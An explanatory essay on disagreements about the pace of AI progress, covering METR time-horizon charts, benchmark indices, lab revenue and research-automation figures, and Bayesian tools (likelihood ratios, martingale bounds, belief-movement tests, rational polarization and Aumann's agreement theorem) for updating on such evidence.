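# How to update beliefs in disagreements about the pace of AI progress

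## What people disagree about when they disagree about the pace of AI progress

The pace of AI progress is how fast AI systems gain abilities and, more loosely, how fast those abilities change research, work and the economy. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around estimates of it. Their estimates differ widely, as do those of the researchers and writers who follow the field for a living.

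In late 2026, few people who disagree about the pace of AI progress dispute that test scores have risen fast. In a November review of the debate, Mother Jones described the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

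People disagree about how useful AI systems are outside tests, how much they have changed the economy, and what comes next. New data often fail to narrow these disagreements. The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors comb that chart for signs that the boom is slowing, or speeding up, "or merely that it confirms what they already believed".

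An optimist about pace expects AI to improve fast. A sceptic about pace expects slower progress, or doubts that the evidence shows fast progress. Neither term implies a view on whether fast progress is welcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is among the most prominent optimists about pace, and Mother Jones quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry" about what he expects in 2027. Similarly, a sceptic may use AI every day and like it.

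"Pace" itself is the harder word, because people use it for at least four different things.

### Scores on well-specified tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new benchmark and someone writes a harder one. Scores on the two are not comparable, so nobody can use them to draw a long trend line.

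One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into an index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the leading models' scores have grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index showed growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.

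METR's remedy is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on software tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then runs each model on the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are how long a person would take, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time.

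*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round numbers: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, at the limit of what the test can measure.

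All these figures are for 50% success, and this is where many arguments about the chart begin. The curve that METR fits is a logistic one, which in its simplest form is

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls off. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 hours is a quarter of 16, so k comes out at about 1: halve the length of the task and the odds of success double. On the same curve the model would have a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. That last step is pure extrapolation, since, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out, there are no data at 95% or 99%. But it gives a sense of the stakes.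 One and the same model has a horizon of two working days or of a coffee break, depending on how often its user can afford a failure.

Marcus calls 50% a low bar, and for most jobs he is right. He also grants that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart, with much lower values. If both horizons double every few months, raising the bar to 80% shortens the horizon but doesn't change how fast it grows. So his objection is a reason to think AI is less capable than it looks, but not that it is improving slowly.

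Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress has sped up on three of four measures, relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. The speedup seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their trend is roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models.

### Reliability in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can therefore learn "almost nothing" from METR's chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are seldom limited, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

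There was little to compare with the benchmark until AI companies recently began publishing figures on how their own researchers use AI. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out a task over many steps without supervision) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a great deal with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also warned, as the ixbt article notes, that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone.

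Ramez Naam, a technology writer, takes these figures as evidence that the popular charts mislead. At 80% success, he puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for vague or impossible requests, which narrows the gap. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a roughly threefold to fourfold gap unexplained.

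How capable the agents look also depends on the success rate chosen. Their time horizon is only a quarter of an hour at an 80% success rate, but they come close to 50% on tasks of two to four hours. In real work, agents seem to fail fairly often even on short tasks, with their success rate falling only gradually as the tasks get longer. An optimist will point to the doubling from 23% to 46% in seven months. Naam answers that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so he disputes the speed of progress as well as the level.

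### Effect on the economy

AI companies publish revenue and user figures more readily than any others. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd shows that much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in each company's share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's own growth rate rises. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its products had more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers, as The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported.

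None of this is yet an effect on the economy. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but an economic effect would appear in what they produce with it or whom they stop hiring. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks that those who predicted rapid improvement "have clearly been correct", so the lack of disruption puzzles him. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asks. Reliability may be part of the answer. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please column by a declared enthusiast for growth and technology, doubts that another record on METR's scale will by itself persuade American companies to rely on agents.

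Experts also expect AI's full economic effect to come much later than the ability behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only by 2116.

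### AI-driven acceleration

AI-driven acceleration is the part of any speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. It gets so much attention because better models could speed up the research that produces even better models.

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. OpenAI's figures, from later that month, suggested a much smaller speed-up. Comparing its 16.4 index points a year with Epoch's 14 implies that progress has sped up by about a sixth, but the comparison cannot show how much of that came from AI and how much from money, staff and computing power.

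Small differences in the index compound, however. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, and at 16.4 almost tenfold. (Naam himself does not believe that the rule carries over to real work.)

### Where the main voices stand

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, is optimistic about the pace of AI progress on nearly every count. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

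The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly. They can accept that benchmark scores are rising steeply and still hold this view, because their scepticism is mainly about how fast the economy will change.

Marcus doubts that the models are reliable and that progress in software carries over to anything else. He does say that Mythos is "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", and he credits much of the recent advance to conventional software tools built around the models. Naam accepts that the charts may accurately show performance on benchmarks, but denies that they show how well the models do actual work.

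The laboratories mostly speak as optimists. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish was more guarded in his response to METR: "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." The laboratories have the best data on the question, but they also have a commercial interest in what the public believes about it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's findings came out.

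Some people's positions depend on the time horizon as well as on what "pace" means. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) called himself moderately bearish about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term. He has short-term doubts because laboratories pay to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He reasons that this spending would be a waste if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

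### Credences and norms of belief

Clarifying what people mean resolves some of the disagreement, but plenty remains. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

People can measure how far apart they are by stating their credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's credence that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029 was 0.5. Somebody whose credence was 0.1 disagreed with him by 0.4, and the two could have asked each other which observations would bring their numbers closer. The outcome alone would not prove either of them wrong, since an event with a probability of 0.1 happens one time in ten.

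A norm of belief is a standard for handling evidence, such as how much to change a belief after a new result or what to check before accepting the result. Whether a person meets the norm depends on what they did with the evidence they had, not on whether they turned out to be right.

People easily confuse whether a forecast was right with whether it was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Zvi told readers who were changing their minds a lot in response to METR's findings that they must have made a mistake earlier. One of his examples is Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, that estimate was too low, but this does not show that Greenblatt reasoned badly, because much of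 METR's evidence came from unreleased models and internal records that outsiders could not see. Zvi replies that people inside the laboratories had been saying loudly that progress was about to speed up, and outsiders could have believed them. His criticism is therefore that the sceptics gave too little weight to the word of people who were well informed but had something to sell, and it is far from obvious how much weight that deserves. Similarly, METR's finding of a doubling does not show that an optimist handled the evidence well if they would have predicted a doubling whatever the data looked like.

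## How far a new result should move a belief

A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is, and Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of belief. If METR's staff would have reported a doubling whatever was happening inside Anthropic, for example, their report shouldn't change anyone's mind about what was happening there.

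The rule is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

Suppose the claim is that AI is speeding up research a good deal at some company, and evaluators find that the company's rate of progress has doubled. For illustration, assume this finding had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. A sceptic who began at 10% moves from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 4 to 9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 31%. Someone who began at 50% moves from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

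One good result can widen the percentage-point gap between two reasonable people even when neither makes a mistake. Here the gap grew from 40 points to 49, while their odds still differ by a factor of nine, as they did before the report. Three independent results of this strength would bring them to 88% and 98%.

The 0.2, the chance of seeing the result if the claim is false, needs the most thought. It also helps to ask how likely the result seemed overall. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi asked readers startled by METR's report, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" If someone thought a result was 90% likely, seeing it can raise their credence in any claim by at most a ninth of its previous value.

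People tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much AI news is weak evidence, such as a demonstration or a new top score, so people who follow the field may overreact to each launch and then underreact to important developments.

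Another common error is to give one's earlier belief too little weight. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that someone who does this may become less confident of a claim after seeing evidence for it. Suppose an optimist is 90% confident, which is odds of 9 to 1, but updates from the square root of those odds, 3 to 1. Favourable news with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 then takes the optimist to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Someone who keeps updating this way will have beliefs that shift with the latest news and never settle.

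### Doubts about the measurement

The likelihood ratio of 4 holds only if the evaluators' method works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method is uninformative, and that an uninformative method would show a doubling with probability 0.6 whether or not AI is speeding up research. The probability of the finding is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.75, and the sceptic's probability rises from 10% to only 16%.

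| Credence before | Doubling found, sound method | Doubling found, doubtful method | No doubling found, sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% | 69% |

The probabilities have to be averaged, not the ratios 4 and 1 (which would give 2.5), because an uninformative method that often shows a doubling produces a large share of all the doublings anyone sees. After the finding, the sceptic at 10% should think it 70% likely that the method was uninformative, while the optimist at 50% should think it only 55% likely. So the sceptic has good reason to trust the measurement less than the optimist does. This can look like an excuse to others, but a sceptic who follows the rule still has to move from 10% to 16%.

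How a bad method would fail matters as much as how likely it is to be bad. If an uninformative method showed a doubling only one time in ten, the ratio would be 3 and the sceptic would end at 25%. Some of METR's caveats describe ways to get a doubling by mistake. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. But METR said the figure might also be too low, because automating more of the research could speed progress up further.

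METR was harsher about informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Enthusiastic staff might well give large numbers whether or not the speedup was real, and in that case the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however large the numbers are.

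### Ten benchmarks are not ten results

One can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence, but only if each ratio is conditional on the earlier results. Suppose ten benchmarks all show a jump, and each jump is twice as likely if progress in AI's general ability has sped up as if it has not. If the jumps were independent, their combined ratio would be 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, which would raise a credence from 10% to 99%.

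Now suppose the jumps may have a common cause, such as laboratories training their models on the kind of short, checkable task that all ten benchmarks contain. Once the first benchmark has jumped, the other nine will probably follow whether or not general ability has sped up, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. At the extreme, all ten jumps provide only as much evidence as one, and a belief of 10% rises to 18%.

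Naam sees a bias of this kind in automatic scoring, which tilts benchmarks in general towards clear-cut tasks. Combining many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of each test's quirks, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias the tests share.

Two figures sometimes rest on almost the same data. The technical card for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from the same index with unreleased models added, so a reader who had already accounted for the first figure should respond only to what the extra models show. Those models may still matter. Zvi grants that the public models alone could have suggested a single step up with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR's interviews and surveys help because they are different kinds of evidence from the index, but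 they come from the same company and partly from people who know the index scores.

Sceptics can double-count as well. Ten columns about AI's failures in real work may all rest on one table of figures from OpenAI. Naam does better by using records from two companies. Many forecasters changed their forecasts in the week after METR's report, mostly because of it, so someone who has already read the report should not count each change as new evidence.

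### What a person should expect to believe later

Before the evaluators publish, a sceptic with a credence of 10% can calculate how each possible result would change it. The chance of a doubling is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and a doubling would raise the sceptic's credence to 31%. The chance of no doubling is 0.74, and that result would lower it to 2.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible credences average exactly 10%.

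This is no accident. For any claim H and any possible result E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The left side is today's credence, and the right side is the average of tomorrow's possible credences, each weighted by its probability. So a person's present credence must equal their expected future credence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

So nobody can count one outcome as evidence and ignore its opposite. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who applied this reasoning to beliefs about danger from AI in 2023, recalls someone worried about AI who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. A sceptic who would count a plateau in progress as support for their view but dismiss a jump as hype makes the same mistake.

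The rule also limits the chance of a large rise in credence. If someone starts with credence p and stops revising it if it ever reaches 2p, their average final credence must still be p. Let q be the chance that it reaches 2p. Those cases contribute at least 2pq to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so 2pq is at most p and q is at most one half. By the same argument, the chance that a credence will ever rise tenfold is at most 10%.

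Carlsmith uses these bounds to challenge people who put the danger very low, and notes that they apply equally to people who are nearly certain of disaster. They also apply to beliefs about pace. A sceptic who gives 2% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 must be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 20%. An optimist at 95% gives 5% to the opposite outcome, so they can allow at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 50%. Quite a few people who state such numbers would probably admit, if asked, that they are less sure than that of how little their estimates will move.

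A practical way to check a belief is to imagine how future evidence would change it. Suppose a sceptic is at 5% on very fast progress, thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will do a week's work unaided, and would go to 20% on seeing it. That possibility alone contributes 10 points to the average of the sceptic's possible future beliefs, so the sceptic should already be at 10% or higher. Carlsmith found a similar inconsistency in his own estimates. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, on seeing such systems, he would be about 92% confident that there would be no catastrophe. He expected to be much less confident than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

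All this assumes that the later self will reason well. In Carlsmith's example, a nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate of the risk while still at home. Similarly, someone who is easily dazzled by demonstrations could decline to update now just because they expect the next one to impress them. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more.

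### When drift is a warning sign

A rational person can sometimes predict which way their belief will move, because only the average change has to be zero. People who are fairly confident should usually expect new evidence to make them more confident. The sceptic at 10% has a 74% chance of becoming a little more sceptical and a 26% chance of becoming much less sceptical. An optimist at 90% likewise has a 74% chance of rising to 97% and a 26% chance of falling to 69%.

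Repeated revisions in the same direction therefore need explaining. If a sceptic has raised their estimate of the pace of progress with every generation of models, and fully expects the next one to raise it again without any matching chance of a large drop, their current estimate is too low. An optimist who keeps finding that less has changed than expected has the same problem in the opposite direction.

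A single big revision is weaker evidence of an earlier mistake than Zvi's verdict on METR's startled readers implies. In the worked example the sceptic could have jumped to 31% having done everything right. (Zvi also worries that some people are now overreacting.)

A belief can drift in a predictable direction without any error in reasoning. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river that may lead to a waterfall, and the same reasoning applies to AI progress. Someone might think it 80% likely that a company will automate AI research by 2030, and think that if this happens there is a 10% chance of progress becoming ten times faster. If they give that speed-up no chance without automation, their credence in it is 8%. It will probably rise to 10% as automation arrives, even though they rightly expect the speed-up not to happen. But automation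 alone justifies a rise only to 10%. If their credence is 50% when automation comes, either they have learned something else or the 10% was wrong.

Forecast dates need care because a median date can move without the forecaster changing their mind. Someone who gives an event a steady 10% chance each year will always put the median about six and a half years ahead, so the date gets a year later with each year that the event doesn't occur.

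It is hard to tell from forecast dates alone whether a forecaster is drifting, as the AI Futures Project's revisions show. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, citing newly tested models and a faster trend in time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly in August, and the group shortened them again in November. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, three in a row towards earlier dates would still happen one time in eight.

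### Measuring how much a person changes their mind

Bayes' rule also limits how much a person's beliefs should move on average. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) wanted a way to judge changes of belief without knowing what the right beliefs would have been. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

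The proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence goes from p to q, movement minus reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Since the average of q must be p, the right side averages zero. In the earlier example, whether or not the evaluators find a doubling, the person at 50% changes their credence by 0.3, to 0.8 or 0.2, so movement is 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

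Suppose someone's credence in fast progress falls from 0.50 to 0.20 after a disappointing model, then rises to 0.35 after a better one and to 0.60 after a striking report. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0625, which sum to a movement of 0.175. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction of 0.01. The person's belief has moved more than seventeen times as much as that reduction would warrant, so they seem to be overreacting to the news.

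But the equality holds only on average, so one path proves very little. A perfect reasoner would follow the same kind of path if the evidence pointed first one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single case. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually gets a definite answer, a simple argument shows that a perfect reasoner's total movement will exceed 5 less than 5% of the time. Better proofs lower this threshold to 2.69 and then to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true value is nearer 1.3. A movement of 0.175 is far below even that.

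Stubbornness is even harder to detect. Someone may reasonably expect a long run of tiny confirmations, with a small chance each time of a shock that settles the matter the other way. If the shock never comes, their credence rises to certainty with very little movement. So a sceptic or an optimist who has barely changed their mind in three years may still have updated correctly.

The test becomes useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to probabilities that over three thousand forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty warranted, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved close to the warranted amount after the economists removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

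Excess movement is consistent with overreacting to news or neglecting earlier beliefs, and too little movement is consistent with underreacting or clinging to a first impression. But the test is poor at detecting a steady drift towards one side, and it needs probabilities of definite events. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no such limit exists for a changing estimate of a quantity when nobody knows the range of values it might take. A forecaster who publishes only an expected date therefore cannot fail the test, so there is good reason to ask for probabilities as well.

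### When one's own model had nearly ruled the result out

Sometimes a forecaster's model gives almost no chance to a result that then occurs. This happened in November to Lifland and colleagues, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up implied by METR's report. A low probability doesn't by itself discredit the model, since every exact benchmark score was improbable beforehand.

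How far a result should lower confidence in a model depends on how much more likely the result was under other models. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in the structure of a model that gave the result a 4% probability, and thinks the result had a 30% probability if the structure is wrong. The odds that the structure is wrong rise from 1:9 to 7.5:9, so the forecaster's credence that it is wrong should rise from 10% to about 45%. A forecaster who never considered that the model might be wrong cannot make this calculation, and will keep trusting the model after every surprise.

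One response to a surprising result is to keep the model and discard the settings that don't match the result. This is ordinary Bayesian updating within the model. But the forecast then rests on settings that seemed far-fetched a week earlier, and if the model lacks something important, no choice of settings will supply it. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on alternatives to Bayes' rule, notes that Bayesian beliefs reliably settle on the truth when the model is correctly specified. A big surprise casts doubt on that condition, so it makes sense to spread one's credence over the old model, some rivals and the possibility that the measurement was bad.

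No evidence can shift a credence of exactly zero, since any multiple of zero is zero. A very small credence that someone picked carelessly is nearly as bad. Carlsmith advises a person whose old estimate was far too low to say "oops" and adopt a better one. There is no good reason to keep updating from a number that never deserved any trust.

### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In the examples so far, both people had to move in the same direction because they agreed on the likelihood ratio. A result with a ratio above 1 raises everybody's credence. Yet people who disagree about AI often read the same report and become more confident in opposite views. Many psychologists have called this irrational.

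*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith has the black pieces and concludes that Jones is stronger. Neither has reasoned badly, because what the evidence implies depends on another fact, which they disagree about.

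Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a famous experiment, usually cited as a case of biased assimilation, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both grew more convinced after reading the same two conflicting studies. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% sure of the opposite on both points. Both believe that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts' general opinion is correct, but only 50% of the time if it is wrong, because of the researchers' bias. After seeing one study on each side, Alice goes from 80% to about 88% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob goes from 20% to about 12%. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each think most experts disagree with them, so the same studies strengthen both their views.

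They don't claim that the people in the experiment thought this way, only that the results cannot rule it out. The effect also doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities. When they chose probabilities at random for the kinds of problem in which divergence is possible, the effect appeared in roughly 5% to 12% of cases.

METR's report is an example, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and a more suspicious reader might suppose that the missing evidence was weak.

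Suppose, again for illustration, that a company that hides its valuable findings would redact heavily with probability 0.8 if AI is speeding up its research and 0.4 if it is not. For a company that hides its embarrassing findings, these probabilities are reversed. An optimist at 70% who is 90% sure that Anthropic hides valuable findings should rise to 80% on seeing heavy redactions. A sceptic at 30% who is 90% sure that it hides embarrassing ones should fall to 20%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they agree on every conditional probability.

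The same numbers imply that if Anthropic had redacted little, the optimist should have dropped to 50% and the sceptic should have risen to 50%, before either had read the extra pages. If the optimist wouldn't have lowered their estimate at all in that case, they have no grounds for raising it because Anthropic redacted a lot.

The example also shows where to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of someone in the dispute. These two disagree about why Anthropic redacts, so arguing over the doubling itself won't resolve their dispute. An outsider with access to the full report could help settle why Anthropic redacts, and Zvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the report.

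Differences in background belief can't justify every reaction to a new result. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people's opinions often change in ways they could have predicted. This breaks the martingale rule that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion. *Rational Polarization* uses the rule against Jern and colleagues, because it holds whatever a person's background beliefs. The paper concludes that predictable polarization can be rational, but it reaches that conclusion only by giving up the standard assumptions. Anyone who keeps them can ask, before METR's next report comes out, whether they already know which way it will move them. If a sceptic knows that it will leave them more sceptical whatever it contains, or an optimist knows that it will leave them more optimistic,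 no disagreement about redactions or anything else can make that reaction a response to evidence.

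## What another person's disagreement should change

Another person's opinion is evidence. If a careful forecaster puts the chance of very fast AI progress at 50%, they probably have reasons, and someone who puts it at 2% should take account of those reasons even before hearing them. The hard part is judging how strong those reasons are likely to be.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

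In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior cannot hold different credences in a claim if those credences are common knowledge. A prior is a person's credence before they see the evidence in question. Credences are common knowledge when each person knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their credences, and trust each other, meet this condition.

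The proof starts with all the situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves possible. If the first person's credence is 70% and this is common knowledge, then it is 70% in every one of these situations, whatever private evidence the person has in each, so the claim's average probability across them must be 70%. If the second person's credence were 40%, the same argument would put the average at 40%. But the two people share a single prior, which gives only one average, so their credences must match.

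In Aumann's example, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, so both move to 1/2.

Updating on another person's estimate is harder when the estimate doesn't reveal the evidence behind it. Someone who has seen three heads in four tosses is at 2/3, the same as someone who has seen one head in one toss. Suppose one person has seen three heads in four tosses and the other three tails in four, and each thinks the other was equally likely to have seen one toss or four. On hearing "1/3", the first person thinks the other probably saw a single toss, and comes down only to 55%. The second comes up only to 45% for the same reason. But if the first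 person had seen just one head in one toss, they would have moved to 48%, so the second can infer from "55%" that they saw four tosses. The first can make the same inference from "45%", so in the next round both say 50%, which is the right answer, without having described their tosses.

People who argue about AI seldom get past the first round. They hear a number, guess that there is little behind it, and stop.

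### Where arguments about AI depart from the theorem

Aumann's theorem applies to a single claim that both people understand the same way, but people who argue about the pace of AI often have different claims in mind. They also distrust one another. A sceptic may see a laboratory head's forecast as a pitch to investors, and an optimist may suspect a critic of saying what readers want to hear. Aumann pointed out that even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic bias.

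Distrusting the other person justifies less disagreement than one might think. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed the research that followed Aumann's paper and found that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions. The two people don't have to be perfect calculators, or certain that the other is honest. If each sees only a small chance that the other is lying or has misunderstood, their estimates can differ only slightly. A mild suspicion of hype therefore can't explain why one person's estimate is 2% and the other's is 50%.

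The most important assumption is that both people have a common prior. Someone who starts from economic history, in which most technologies took decades to spread, and someone who starts from the growth of computing power may have different priors. If they do, exchanging credences won't necessarily lead them to agree. But some of what people call a prior is old evidence they can share, such as how long factories took to adopt electricity.

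Cowen and Hanson also describe a way to tell that a disagreement has gone wrong. If two people with a common prior are using each other's opinions properly, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below the one they have just stated. In practice, a sceptic who has just said "5%" knows that the optimist will give a higher number.

### Whether people who keep disagreeing overrate themselves

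Cowen and Hanson think disagreements usually last because people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Because people readily criticise such self-flattery in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break standards they hold everyone else to, mostly without noticing.

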